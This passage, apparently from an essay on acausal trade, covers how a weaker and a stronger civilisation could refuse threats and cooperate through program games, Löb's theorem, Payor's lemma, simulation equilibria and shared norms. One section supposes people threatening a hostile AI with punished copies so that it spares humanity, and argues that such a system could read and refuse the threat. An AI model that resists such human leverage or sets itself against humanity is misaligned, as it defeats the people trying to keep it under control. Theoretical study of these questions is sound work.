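Real agents don't always keep their resolutions to refuse threats, and this matters more when the threatener loses less by carrying out the threat. If the researcher in the virus example cared only about her average winnings, she would release the virus only when she thought the chance of payment was above 60 per cent, so a system that refused half the time would be safe from her. But if the crash cost her only $1 million, a chance of 1 in 100 would be enough for her to release it. A much richer party may lose little by burning a few hillsides, in which case Ash's refusal has to be almost perfectly reliable.

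*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) examines a way to limit the damage when a threat fails. The agent adopts a surrogate goal, something harmless that it treats as just as important as what it really cares about. Ash might resolve to react to a blue boulder on Birch as it would to a burnt garden. Birch could then threaten to paint a boulder blue, and if Ash refused, Birch would paint it and the gardens would survive. Birch would gain equally from either threat, so Ash might have to give in slightly less often to threats against the gardens to make Birch prefer the boulder. If Birch overlooked the boulder and threatened the gardens, that adjustment would change Ash's response, perhaps for the worse.

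A surrogate goal works only if the threatener believes it is real, which is less of a problem for a party whose mind the threatener can read. Unlike a policy of never giving in, it leaves the threatener no worse off. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, studies a wider class of such measures, which make every party better off whatever its original strategy was. Roughly, the parties reduce the harm a conflict would do but bargain as though the harm were unchanged. Ash would still give up monuments whenever it gave in, so such a measure supplements refusal but doesn't replace it.

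### Threateners who don't care whether the threat works

Some threateners might punish refusal even when they know doing so won't change anything. If a fraction *f* of the potential blackmailers in the virus example are stubborn in this way and the rest release the virus only when they foresee payment, a system that always refuses loses an average of 150*f* million dollars per blackmailer, while one that always pays loses 100 million. Refusing is better if *f* is below two thirds.

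Giving in only to stubborn threateners seems even better. Soares objects that others would then make themselves stubborn and hide that they had done so on purpose. He expects such exploitation to be common enough that agents who follow logical decision theory refuse anyway, though he calls this a strong guess.

A stronger party might also commit itself before reading the weaker one. It would then have to estimate how often parties like Ash give in, and Ash's own firmness would help only as far as it was typical of them. This seems the most serious gap in the case for refusal, because being able to read Ash perfectly is no use to a party that has already bound itself to burn. The stronger party does have a reason to read first, since a threat against a firm target is pure loss, but the fear of being second in a commitment race gives it a reason not to wait.

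Soares also considers threats made by people against an AI. Suppose people resolve that, if they survive, they will run many copies of a hostile AI system and give them low rewards unless it spared humanity. If the system cares only about its rewards, sparing people could seem to be its best option. Soares replies that people would have to recognise that the system doesn't give in to threats, and then spend resources punishing it anyway. Anyone who defends the plan because it might work concedes the point, since the threat then depends on its chance of success. The system can read that dependence in the people threatening it, but they can't read its response. A weaker party that can protect itself by refusing therefore has little prospect of extorting anything.

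Yudkowsky's original response to Roko described a policy of accepting every mutually beneficial acausal trade and ignoring every attempt at blackmail. He thought this was obviously an equilibrium but acknowledged that nobody had formally proved it. A proof would need a definition of blackmail that specifies the default, which the photographer example shows can be hard.

Andrew Critch, who has proved theorems about cooperation between programs, argues in *Acausal normalcy* that focusing on the worst possible trades is a poor way to find good ones. Some people had told him that thinking about acausal trade had harmed the mental health of people they knew, which he attributes to how others had framed the subject. He advises against fixating on any one partner, especially one that might behave badly, when there may be a great many others. This advice fits Ash's incentives, though it doesn't prove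 that hostile partners are rare. Studying one possible threatener closely takes effort and can only give it more reason to make threats, whereas Ash can decide to refuse threats without knowing who might make them.

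## Proving facts about a stronger agent instead of simulating it

Ash can refuse threats without studying anybody, but it needs to know something about Birch before they can trade. Ash is far too weak to simulate Birch, but it might prove that Birch will cooperate without predicting anything else Birch will do, just as a schoolchild can prove that the product of two enormous even numbers is even without multiplying them.

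Researchers study this possibility in program games, where each player submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. Ash and Birch can't read each other's programs, so proofs could help them at most as much as they help players in these games.

### A program that cooperates when it finds a proof

The simplest cooperative program checks whether the other program is an exact copy of itself, cooperates if it is, and defects otherwise. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that two players who both submit this program are in equilibrium. With the $1 and $3 payoffs, each gets $3, and a player who switched to any other program would get at most $1. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) objects that such programs split into groups that defect against each other, because two players who write the same idea in slightly different code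 fail each other's check.

A more flexible program, called FairBot, searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs start from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that is going to defect.

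When two FairBots meet, they cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove. This result is harder to predict, because each program seems to be waiting for a proof that the other will cooperate, which depends on the other finding a proof about it, and so on without end. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report asking about 100 computer science students and faculty what would happen. Around 95 per cent guessed that the proof search would fail and the programs would defect.

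### Löb's theorem

The proof uses Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Suppose a set of axioms proves that if a certain statement is provable from those axioms, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, the axioms then prove the statement itself.

The condition is stronger than it sounds. Axioms can't safely prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if it is provable, even though we would expect this to hold. If they proved it about a false statement, they would also prove the false statement.

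If the statement that both FairBots cooperate is provable, each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so the statement is true. Anyone can prove this conditional by reading the two programs. By Löb's theorem, the statement is then provable, so both FairBots find a proof and cooperate.

Löb's theorem avoids the regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Applied to the FairBots, its proof goes roughly like this:

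1. Let Ψ be the sentence "If Ψ is provable, both programs cooperate."
2. Suppose Ψ is provable. Then it is also provable that Ψ is provable, and together these facts yield a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. The programs find that proof and cooperate. So if Ψ is provable, both programs cooperate. This is exactly what Ψ says, so steps 2 and 3 have proved Ψ.
4. Since Ψ is provable, both programs cooperate.

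At no point does anyone have to work through one program's reasoning about the other's reasoning about the first.

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection may both seem self-consistent, and which one occurs depends on which move requires a proof. Critch and colleagues describe a program called CUPOD, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", which defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two CUPODs with large enough search limits defect against each other, because a proof that they defect would make them defect, and Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists.

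Two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different programming languages and their full sets of axioms contradict each other. Barasz and colleagues show that they need only share a core of axioms strong enough for the argument. This is encouraging for Ash and Birch, whose mathematicians developed their subject separately.

### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a shorter argument for a slightly different kind of agent. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* uses his lemma to show how a whole group can cooperate. It estimates that the proof takes about 6 lines, compared with about 18 for an argument that first proves Löb's theorem.

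Let *x* be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates, and let □*x* mean that the group can prove *x*. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* calls the group trustworthy if □*x* → *x*, meaning that the group cooperates if it can prove that it will. By the lemma, if the group cooperates whenever it can prove that it is trustworthy, then it does cooperate.

| Line | In words | Why it holds |
|---|---|---|
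| 1. *x* → (□*x* → *x*) | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy. | If *x* is true, then "if □*x*, then *x*" is true as well. |
| 2. □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*) | If the group can prove that it cooperates, it can prove that it is trustworthy. | The group can prove line 1 and apply it. |
| 3. □(□*x* → *x*) → *x* | If the group can prove that it is trustworthy, it cooperates. | This is the assumption. |
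| 4. □*x* → *x* | The group is trustworthy. | Lines 2 and 3 together imply it. |
| 5. □(□*x* → *x*) | The group can prove that it is trustworthy. | Lines 1 to 4 are such a proof. |
| 6. *x* | The group cooperates. | Lines 3 and 5 together imply it. |

This proof doesn't need a sentence that refers to itself. But a reader of the post pointed out an odd consequence of the rule that the group's members follow. If a member could prove that the group will never prove its own cooperation, the group would count as trustworthy by default, and the member would cooperate. Someone replied that Löb's theorem rules out such a proof when □*x* covers proofs of any length. However, an agent can prove that no *short* proof exists, so a version for agents with limited searches must track proof lengths. The comments sketch a version that distinguishes short, medium and long proofs, but they don't calculate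 how long each must be.

### How much proof searching the weaker party needs

Real agents can't search through proofs of unlimited length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for limited proof searches and applies it to agents like FairBot. The Journal of Symbolic Logic published a later version in 2019 as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*.

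Suppose the weaker party's program has a basic search limit of *m* characters and the stronger party's has a limit of *n*. Each program adds an allowance *G*(*ℓ*) to its limit, where *ℓ* is the length of its opponent's code. Critch calls a program fair if the axioms prove that it will cooperate whenever its opponent's cooperation with it has a proof within its total limit. He shows that for any two fair designs there is a threshold *r* such that the programs cooperate whenever *m* and *n* both exceed *r*.

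The two limits can therefore differ by any amount, as long as both are above the threshold. A weaker party whose limit is just above *r* can cooperate with a stronger one that searches through proofs of 10<sup>100</sup> characters.

The allowance has to satisfy *G*(*ℓ*) > 6*f*(2<sup>*ℓ*</sup>), where *f*(*k*) is any function that grows more slowly than *k* but fast enough to cover the extra length of proofs about other proofs. Critch expects this extra length to be roughly proportional to the length of the original proof in practice. In that case *f*(*k*) can be (log<sub>2</sub> *k*)², and *G*(*ℓ*) only has to exceed 6*ℓ*². For a program of 1,000 characters, the allowance must exceed 6 million characters.

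This allowance depends mainly on the length of the stronger party's program and hardly at all on how far that program can search. The search limit affects it only because the program has to contain the number. Raising the limit from a million to 10<sup>100</sup> adds 313 binary digits to the code. If the rest of the code is 1,000 characters long, the weaker party's allowance rises from about 6.2 million characters to about 10.7 million.

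The theorem guarantees that *r* exists but doesn't give its size, which can differ for each pair of designs. If the weaker party's limit is too low for the proof to fit, it defects. No proof that it cooperates then exists, so the stronger party can't find one however long it searches, and both get $1. Above the threshold, each gets $3, so the stronger party's extra power doesn't earn it anything either.

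Even if a proof is short enough, finding it can take far too long. The search that Critch and colleagues use in their examples tries every string of characters in alphabetical order. With only two symbols, there are more than 10<sup>30</sup> strings of up to 100 characters. But the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs check the proof that they cooperate first, they finish in a fraction of a second. A weaker party that knows roughly how the proof should go therefore needs only enough computing power to write it out and check it.

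Two of the ten open problems that Critch and colleagues list are about exactly how long the proofs have to be. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues have since used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify many results about limited searches in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). Some of their theorems still depend on unproven assumptions about proof length. Their software can also automatically write the proofs of cooperation for pairs of programs, according to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians.

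### Why giving the benefit of the doubt doesn't help

A weaker party that can't prove much might prefer CUPOD to FairBot, since CUPOD cooperates when its search fails. But Critch and colleagues conjectured that if FairBot and CUPOD had the same large search limit, FairBot would defect and CUPOD would cooperate, leaving FairBot with $4 and CUPOD with nothing.

CUPOD and FairBot are almost mirror images, with cooperation and defection exchanged. If they were exact mirror images, they would make opposite moves. CUPOD would cooperate and FairBot would defect, because FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. But the two moves might not be interchangeable in the axioms, for example because one is easier to describe.

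Duclaux and colleagues remove this obstacle by designing a proof system that treats the moves alike. They include an axiom that one move is the number 0 and the other is 1, but leave open which is which. Swapping the moves throughout a proof then gives another valid proof of the same length. FairBot's search therefore succeeds exactly when CUPOD's does. If both succeeded, FairBot would cooperate with a defector, which is impossible. So both fail, and by default FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates.

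This result holds for every search limit, but only if both programs have the same one. A CUPOD with a much higher limit might prove that FairBot's search fails, and so defend itself by defecting. A weaker party would have a lower limit, so it couldn't count on this defence.

A program that always cooperates can do badly even against one that seems merely cautious. Critch and colleagues describe a program called DIMCID that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They expected it to cooperate with a program that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues show that it defects. If DIMCID defects, that statement is true because its first half is false. A short proof that DIMCID defects would therefore make it defect, and Löb's theorem again implies that such a proof exists.

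FairBot cooperates with a cooperate-rock, even though defecting would earn it $4. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw, for much the same reason that Soares does. They propose another program, PrudentBot, that cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but not with cooperate-rocks.

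To show that FairBot defects against a defector, PrudentBot has to show that FairBot's search finds no proof that the defector cooperates. This requires an extra axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, since inconsistent axioms would prove everything. Critch and colleagues left open whether PrudentBot could work with a limited search. Unequal computing power might make this easier for the stronger party, which could run the weaker party's whole search against a defector and see it fail. The weaker party can't do the same in return, but it should expect a capable partner to check whether it is a cooperate-rock, an agent that always cooperates. Being generous won't help it pass that check.

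### Letting the stronger party do the simulating

A program that searches for proofs can also cooperate with one that runs simulations. Suppose Ash submits FairBot, and Birch submits a program that simulates Ash's and copies its move. If Birch's cooperation is provable, Ash's program finds the proof and cooperates, so Birch's does too. By Löb's theorem, Birch's cooperation is therefore provable, and both programs cooperate as long as the proof fits within Ash's search limit.

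This arrangement suits unequal parties because Birch does all the simulating, and Ash only has to prove something about a very simple rule. Birch also has no reason to replace the rule with defection, because Ash would then find no proof and defect, and Birch would get $1 instead of $3. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) covers similar pairings between programs that use proofs and programs that use simulation.

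If both programs simulate, they can stop the regress by cooperating immediately with a small probability ε instead of simulating and copying each other. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) compares this method to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

Suppose ε is 5 per cent. The chain of simulations that a program starts then contains 0.95/0.05 = 19 simulations on average. About 1 chain in 100 contains 90 or more, since 0.95<sup>90</sup> is about 0.01. A higher ε makes the chains shorter but increases the chance of cooperating with a defector:

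| Chance of stopping | Average number of simulations | Average payoff to a program that always defects |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | $1.03 |
| 5% | 19 | $1.15 |
| 20% | 4 | $1.60 |
| 50% | 1 | $2.50 |

A program that cooperates always gets $3, and one that always defects gets 1 + 3ε dollars, so cooperating pays more as long as ε is below two thirds. When ε is 5 per cent, a program using this method gets on average only 5 cents less against a defector than it would by defecting.

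These averages assume that every simulation takes the same amount of computation. Suppose instead that running Birch's program once takes as much computation as running Ash's a million times. If both programs stop 5 per cent of the time, a chain that Ash starts runs Birch's program an average of 0.95/(1 − 0.95²), or about 9.7, times. Those runs take as much computation as running Ash's own program nearly 10 million times. Ash could reduce this by stopping more often, but it has to stop less than two thirds of the time to give Birch a reason to cooperate. It must therefore simulate Birch in more than a third of games, so it can't use this method if it lacks the computing power to run Birch's program even once.

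With three players, if each program simulates both of the others, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε more on average, where ε is the chance that a program acts without simulating anyone (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*). When ε is 5 per cent, the average is 1.9, so the number of simulations tends to grow exponentially. Simulating one randomly chosen player doesn't always work either. A player who sees a simulated partner defect may not be able to tell whether the partner cheated or was punishing someone else, and so may not know whom to punish.

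In one solution, the programs act as if they were playing a repeated game. Each program uses a shared sequence of random numbers to decide how many earlier rounds to imagine. If there are none, it moves immediately. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs in the earlier rounds and responds to what they did. Each simulated program is in an earlier round than the program simulating it, so the simulations eventually end.

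Cooper and colleagues prove that, with this shared sequence, such programs can reach any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the others could force it down to. They also prove that programs based on simulation can't achieve everything that program games allow if each player has only its own random numbers. Parties who have never been in contact would struggle to find a shared sequence. Running the algorithm exactly as written can also take a great deal of computation. With two players, each additional round triples the number of program runs, so at 5 per cent the average number of runs is infinite unless the programs store their results and reuse them.

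Oesterheld argues that simulation is more efficient than proof, since a blind search for proofs takes so long. Critch and colleagues reply that a proof search can be faster if it begins with arguments that resolve the regress. A party too weak to run its partner can only use proof. But Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything useful about a program that is hard to interpret, such as a large neural network. Simulation would still work on such a program, but only for a party with enough computing power to run it.

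### What makes a short proof possible

A huge program can have a short proof of cooperation if it is designed to make cooperation easy to prove. Suppose Birch's program has a trillion characters that plan its farming, followed by ten lines that simulate Ash and plant gardens exactly when Ash carves monuments, whatever the plan recommended. Ash can ignore how the planning code works if it can prove that the last ten lines always determine what Birch does. That requires showing that the planning code always finishes and never rewrites those lines. If the rule is instead scattered through the trillion characters, the shortest proof may be far too long for Ash to find, even if Birch would cooperate.

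As Critch and colleagues note, FairBot rewards only legible cooperation. Proofs partly answer Soares's worry that a cheat could fake legibility, because no agent, however intelligent, can validly prove a false statement from sound axioms. If the two parties were in contact, the stronger one could write the proof and the weaker one could check it. The weaker party would also have to make sure that the code it read was the code that would run, and that the statement proved was the one it wanted proved.

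The weaker party also needs the program's code, or a specification it has reason to trust, because it has to identify the program that a proof is about. With the allowance of 6*ℓ*² characters, it would have to search through proofs of up to 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> characters for a program of a trillion characters. A short specification of the last ten lines, with good evidence that the program obeys it, would be much more useful than the full text.

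Work on Vingean reflection, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, studies how an agent can reason about a smarter one whose actions it can't predict. Someone playing a strong chess engine can't predict its moves, because if they could, they would play as well as it does. But they can predict that it will probably win, because they know it aims to win, and that its moves will be legal, because they know it is constrained to follow the rules.

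If Ash knows only that Birch wants monuments and will be clever about getting them, it should expect Birch to take the monuments without planting anything if it can. Ash would do better to know a constraint on Birch's behavior, such as a rule that Birch plants whenever Ash carves. Ash could rely on that rule without being able to follow the rest of Birch's thinking, just as a person can rely on a chess engine to make legal moves without being able to follow how it chooses them.

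Löb's theorem also limits how much a weaker party can trust a stronger one's reasoning. Suppose Ash and Birch use the same axioms, and Ash wants to accept everything Birch proves. Ash would have to prove, for every statement, that if the axioms prove it, it is true. By Löb's theorem, Ash's axioms would then prove every statement, including the false ones. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. FairBot avoids it because it needs only one such conditional, about its own cooperation and its partner's, and the two programs make that conditional true. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) develops logics for agents that avoid Löb's theorem, but leaves open whether those agents would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

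### When the weaker party has no code to read

Ash has only beliefs about which program Birch might be running. Duclaux and colleagues study programs in the same position. One version of FairBot takes each program its opponent might be running and looks for a proof that the program would cooperate with it. It cooperates if the programs with proofs have a high enough total probability. Unlike the original FairBot, this version can be cheated, because its opponent may be running a program for which it found no proof, or one it never considered.

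They also prove a general limit. Suppose each player could change its program to make any move it liked without changing what the other player believes about it. Then the equilibria in which neither player randomises have exactly the same outcomes as in the original game, where programs aren't readable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means both players defect.

If Birch can stop planting without changing Ash's beliefs, then in equilibrium it doesn't plant, because stopping saves labour and Birch still gets the same monuments. Ash then gets nothing by carving and at least $1 by never carving, so it doesn't carve either.

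## Shared norms in place of models of particular partners

Ash has beliefs about civilisations of Birch's kind but can't single out Birch, so Birch can stop planting without changing those beliefs. If all such civilisations stopped, Ash's scholars might reach a different conclusion. A rule that the whole kind follows could therefore support a trade that Birch's good conduct alone can't.

In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), the mathematician Critch similarly proposes that a civilisation should spend less effort on particular partners and more on norms. These are simple rules of conduct that many agents could derive and follow without modelling each other individually.

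### From single bargains to a society

Critch wants to replace the story in which two civilisations run nested simulations of each other until they agree on an exchange. He thinks they could reach the same agreement with far less computation by writing arguments about each other, since Löb's theorem and Payor's lemma avoid the regress of simulations within simulations.

A commenter doubts Critch's claim that simulation is never worth the computing power it uses. They argue that a civilisation could combine simulation with argument, and could fill in the inner simulations with results it already has instead of nesting them. This may be right about strong civilisations, but it doesn't help a party that can't simulate its partner even once, so Critch's claim is most secure for the weaker side.

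He also thinks it is inefficient to bargain with one partner at a time. Suppose only Birch wants Ash to carve monuments, while a thousand civilisations mildly want Ash to clean its rivers. If each of the thousand would give Ash a hundredth as much in return as Birch would, Ash gets ten times as much for cleaning the rivers as for carving. Ash also doesn't have to work out whether Birch exists, because it only needs to know what civilisations tend to want.

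Critch describes these civilisations as a society as well as an economy. Two of them might agree on an exchange that harms a third, and a norm against such exchanges can be written down as briefly as the exchange itself. A civilisation can also refuse whole kinds of trade, as countries do when they impose an embargo. Each member therefore has some influence over what the society comes to value or tolerate. Critch calls this a kind of vote but doesn't say how much a weak member's vote counts.

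### How a norm can support itself

The reasoning behind a norm can look circular. Ash should keep it because others do, and they keep it because parties like Ash do. Critch thinks Payor's lemma shows how to avoid this circularity. By the lemma, if each member of a group will cooperate given proof that the group is trustworthy, the group cooperates. Critch describes moral reflection in the same form. Ash's scholars ask whether civilisations would obey a rule if their own reflection supported obeying it. If the scholars can show that civilisations would, Ash obeys. If all civilisations decide this way, they all obey, without having to work through layers of each other's reasoning.

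Critch suggests that moral philosophers, and to some extent theologians, have long been doing something roughly like this. He doesn't claim that all moral philosophy is good at it, or that many philosophers would describe their work this way.

The comparison has two gaps. The lemma assumes that every member of the group follows the conditional rule, so Ash can't use it to find out whether Birch is a member. It also applies equally well to almost any conduct. If every civilisation in the group would paint its roofs blue on proof that the whole group would do so, they would all have blue roofs. Something else has to explain why distant civilisations would apply this reasoning to the same rule.

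### Finding the same rule independently

Critch's explanation is that some rules stand out. The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people coordinate when they can't communicate, and an option that each expects the others to pick is now called a Schelling point. In a later essay, *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), Critch uses the example of two people who have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow but haven't settled where or when, and who both know the phones are down. Most people would go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. If ten strangers had to join the same meeting, each person could be more confident in that guess, because a large group's most common choice is easier to predict than one person's choice.

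Critch applies this to moral questions. He imagines asking members of every successful civilisation whether stealing is good or bad, when each is trying to give the most common answer and knows that the others are too. He argues that they would say "bad":

1. Anything that maintains plans and resources needs some of them to stay where it put them, so a civilisation has an obvious use for a norm against stealing.
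2. It is hard to describe a civilisation that flourishes while openly holding that stealing is good, since its members would spend so much on guarding things from each other.
3. The contrast is easy to notice, and each respondent can expect the others to notice it.
4. "Bad" is therefore the answer that each expects the others to give.

The answer means only that stealing counts against an act, other things being equal. It allows for exceptions.

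Critch expects norms about respecting boundaries to be common, and the norm against stealing is one of them. A boundary in his sense is anything that roughly separates the causes at work on one side from those on the other, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence, a computer firewall or a national border. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. "Get my consent before entering my home" is a norm of this kind, while "copy each season's fashions" isn't. In reply to a reader, Critch explained that anyone can see a boundary, so someone who thinks about a norm concerning it can easily imagine others thinking about the same one. He suggests that other civilisations should get our consent before visiting Earth, and that distant ones should get it before filling our surroundings with copies of themselves.

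This account favours weaker parties, because the rules most likely to stand out are those with short arguments. Critch suggests a norm against making norms too hard to discover in the time available. But he also gives an example of a short argument misleading people, in which 10 per cent of a population would call something good for a simple reason, 20 per cent would call it bad for a simple reason, and 70 per cent would call it good for a reason too complicated for most others to follow. Someone who understands only the simple reasons sees twice as much support for "bad" as for "good" and may guess wrong. A weaker party is in this position whenever the stronger ones know something that it can't work out.

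Critch's definition of stealing also protects the weak less than it first seems to. He defines stealing as taking resources, without permission, from an agent or system capable of mutual coordination, in a way that upsets expectations about who controls what. He excludes predation and parasitism when they are stable enough for everyone to expect them. If strong civilisations had always exploited weak ones and everyone expected it, the definition might not count this as stealing. It might also not cover taking from a party too simple to coordinate with anyone.

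Birch also doesn't cross any boundary of Ash's when it leaves its own hills unplanted. Critch argues similarly that mutually beneficial trade is good, but he defines such trade as an exchange that helps each side survive, grow or reproduce, and gardens on Birch don't help Ash do any of these. A boundary norm would matter more to Ash if its people cared how Birch treated weaker neighbours within Birch's reach. Ash could then respect its own neighbours, expecting Birch to do the same.

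One reader of the later essay saw no argument that it was bad to steal from civilisations with no causal connection to one's own. The reader hoped that successful civilisations would extend to them the norms learned from dealing with neighbours, and thought this more likely where power is widely spread. Critch agreed, and predicted that people will eventually settle on an idea of causation under which distant civilisations aren't a special case. That would be a major change to decision theory, and he doesn't develop it there.

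### Recognising a norm and keeping it

Everyone in the Paris example wants to be where the others are. In the imagined survey on stealing, a respondent likewise gains by matching the others and loses nothing by saying "bad". But planting gardens takes labour, and Birch would rather have the monuments without doing that work. So even if minds of every kind would name the same norm, it doesn't follow that they would keep it.

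Critch distinguishes between recognising a norm, endorsing it and following it, and allows that a norm could be the recognised answer across the cosmos even if hardly anybody follows it. In the comments, he recalls communities near where he grew up in which anyone trying to give the same answer as everyone else would have said premarital sex was bad, although most people were having it.

Some readers doubted that even this recognition would be universal. One suggested that a civilisation which robs outsiders would find the question about stealing unnatural and split it in two, with one answer for stealing from insiders and another for stealing from outsiders. Critch replied that robbing another group is stealing at the next scale up, where the groups are members of something larger that can flourish through trade or perish through conflict. The reader found this plausible but noted that laws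 are harder to enforce at larger scales. No one can enforce laws between civilisations that can't reach each other.

Another commenter described stopping AI coding agents that had gone wrong and reclaiming their resources. A civilisation of countless agents serving one central superintelligence might do this constantly. It might regard asking permission as wasteful, or never think of stealing as a moral question. Critch asked how often the centre would intervene. He thought that if it overrode its parts after most of their steps, it would be strange to call them separate agents, and the boundary should be drawn around the whole system. This is a fair defence of his definition, but it leaves the civilisation with only one boundary, its own. If the civilisation had also taken over its whole planet, it would have had no practice in respecting anyone else's boundaries.

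### Contracts simpler than the agents who follow them

Vladimir Nesov suggests that very large agents could coordinate through what he calls a contract, a small computation that several parties allow to influence part of what they do. They decide to allow this based on the kind of computation it is, before they see its output. Because they all consult the same computation, it can produce instructions for each party that fit with everyone else's. Laws, social norms and moral principles work like this among people, each governing a narrow part of many lives in the same way.

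A small computation has the same result whoever runs it, like the sum on the two distant calculators. A huge agent that consults a contract therefore gets the same answer as a modest one, and the modest agent doesn't have to understand anything else about its partner. The contract is similar to the ten lines at the end of Birch's trillion-character program, except that Ash finds it by reasoning instead of by reading the program.

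The commenter debating Nesov gave him a concrete case. Part of the universe has drifted out of reach, and it contains a powerful being that will give $1,000,000 to charity if you burn $1,000, and only $1,000 if you don't. For Nesov, the contract is the fact that the being exists and that you know about it, because that fact determines what both of you should do. But the case assumes this knowledge, and the commenter kept asking how anyone could tell that a "giant messy agent" would follow a contract instead of laughing at those who did.

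Nesov answered that a party only has to follow the contract, not check on particular partners. The contract's terms can depend on how many agents follow it. People already use assurance contracts, in which each signatory has to contribute only if enough others sign. Under an acausal version, Ash could be required to carve only if enough civilisations of Birch's type give the contract influence, and Ash wouldn't need to know whether Birch was one of them. Nesov also expects agents to give some influence to many contracts at once, which makes finding exactly the right one less important.

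This makes it easier for Ash to know what the shared rule requires, but it doesn't explain why Birch would let the rule influence its choices. A comment on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* describes a similar limit. It says that acausal trade can widen coordination by having each party carry out its part of a shared policy, but that choosing policies in advance doesn't establish coordination between agents who had never thought about each other.

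The commenter in the debate with Nesov suggested another way for a weaker party to learn about a stronger one. Many large agents were once small, so a party that can't model a large agent might be able to model its younger self, see what it committed to, and act on that. The large agent could later check that the weaker party had done its share, then do its own. For Ash, this would mean studying how young civilisations of Birch's type bind themselves, which may be much easier than studying what they become. But the commitments would have to come very early, from minds that were still likely to make bad ones. Ash would also need to know that Birch couldn't undo the commitment once it was clever enough to want to.

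### One cheat among a thousand

Suppose there are 1,000 civilisations of Birch's type, Ash can't tell them apart, and the norm is to plant gardens for peoples like Ash's. Assume Ash carves monuments for each one with a probability equal to the true proportion of them that plant. Let each civilisation value the monuments it gets at *b* and the resources it needs for planting at *c*.

If one civilisation stops planting and the others carry on, the proportion that plants falls by a thousandth. The civilisation that stops loses *b*/1,000 and saves *c*, so keeping the norm is worthwhile only if *b* is more than 1,000 times *c*. Economists call this a free-rider problem, because each member benefits from the type's reputation but has almost no effect on it.

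The calculation changes if the members' choices move together. Suppose that whatever one civilisation decides, a fraction *r* of the others decide too, because they reason in the same way. The civilisation makes up 1/1,000 of the type, and those that move with it make up 999*r*/1,000. These add up to *r* + (1 − *r*)/1,000. A logical decision theorist counts the whole of this as depending on its choice, so it keeps the norm if

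(*r* + (1 − *r*)/1,000) × *b* > *c*.

| Fraction of the others that move together (*r*) | *b* must be more than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 times *c* |
| 0.001 | 500 times *c* |
| 0.01 | 91 times *c* |
| 0.1 | 9.9 times *c* |
| 0.5 | 2 times *c* |
| 1 | *c* |

With the $1 and $3 payoffs, *b* is three times *c*, so about a third of the others have to move together. This is the blind version of the condition for honouring a bargain, *p* − *q* > *s*, applied to a whole type. If the type has a million members instead of a thousand, the figure for *r* = 0.1 hardly changes, but a civilisation whose choice is independent of all the others now needs a benefit of a million times the cost. In a large universe, almost everything depends on *r*. (Evidential cooperation in large worlds relies on the same kind of correlation.)

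Critch's advice to produce what many civilisations value can raise *b*. If enough partners respond that the total benefit is 50 times the cost, *r* only has to be about 2 per cent. A norm might also raise *r*. Civilisations that follow it because they have all found the same short argument are, in effect, doing the same calculation, so their choices are correlated. But a civilisation that recognises the norm can still consider making an exception for itself. If civilisations reason differently at that stage, *r* may be small even though they all agree on what the norm is.

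The assumption that Ash's expectation tracks the true proportion matters just as much. Ash never sees the gardens on Birch, so its estimate can be right only if it can reason about whatever makes such civilisations plant. Suppose Ash's estimate reflects only a fraction *k* of any change in the true proportion. The left side of the condition is then multiplied by *k*. If *r* is 0.1 and *k* is a half, *b* has to be about 20 times *c*, and if *k* is zero, no benefit is large enough.

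A short argument for a norm helps Ash, because Ash can follow it too. But if civilisations of Birch's type gave up planting because of an argument for breaking the norm that was far too long for Ash to follow, Ash's estimate might not change. Stronger parties would then lose nothing by acting on such arguments, and would have a reason to look for them. Ash might expect this search without being able to follow it, just as the less able players in Yudkowsky's example expect cheating in private rounds that they can't identify. A weaker party that only trusts the short argument will expect too much cooperation from stronger ones.

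Ash might also use a threshold, always carving if it thinks at least 60 per cent of the type plants and never carving otherwise. If 90 per cent plant now, a tenth of the type could stop together without losing any monuments. Other groups would then have the same reason to stop, until one more group stopping would take the proportion below 60 per cent. The proportion that plants therefore tends to fall until it is only slightly above the threshold. Ash would do better to carve a little less whenever the proportion falls, even slightly.

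### Whether the strong would settle on norms

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, asked Critch why distant civilisations would arrive at norms. Each could instead work out what it ultimately wants, express this as a utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number), and merge that function with everyone else's, so that they all pursue a single combined goal.

Critch replied that agreeing to a merger leaves a party vulnerable, so the parties need rules about boundaries before they merge. They have to decide, for example, whether to add their utilities or multiply them, and what to do about a partner that has exaggerated its desires in order to gain from the merger.

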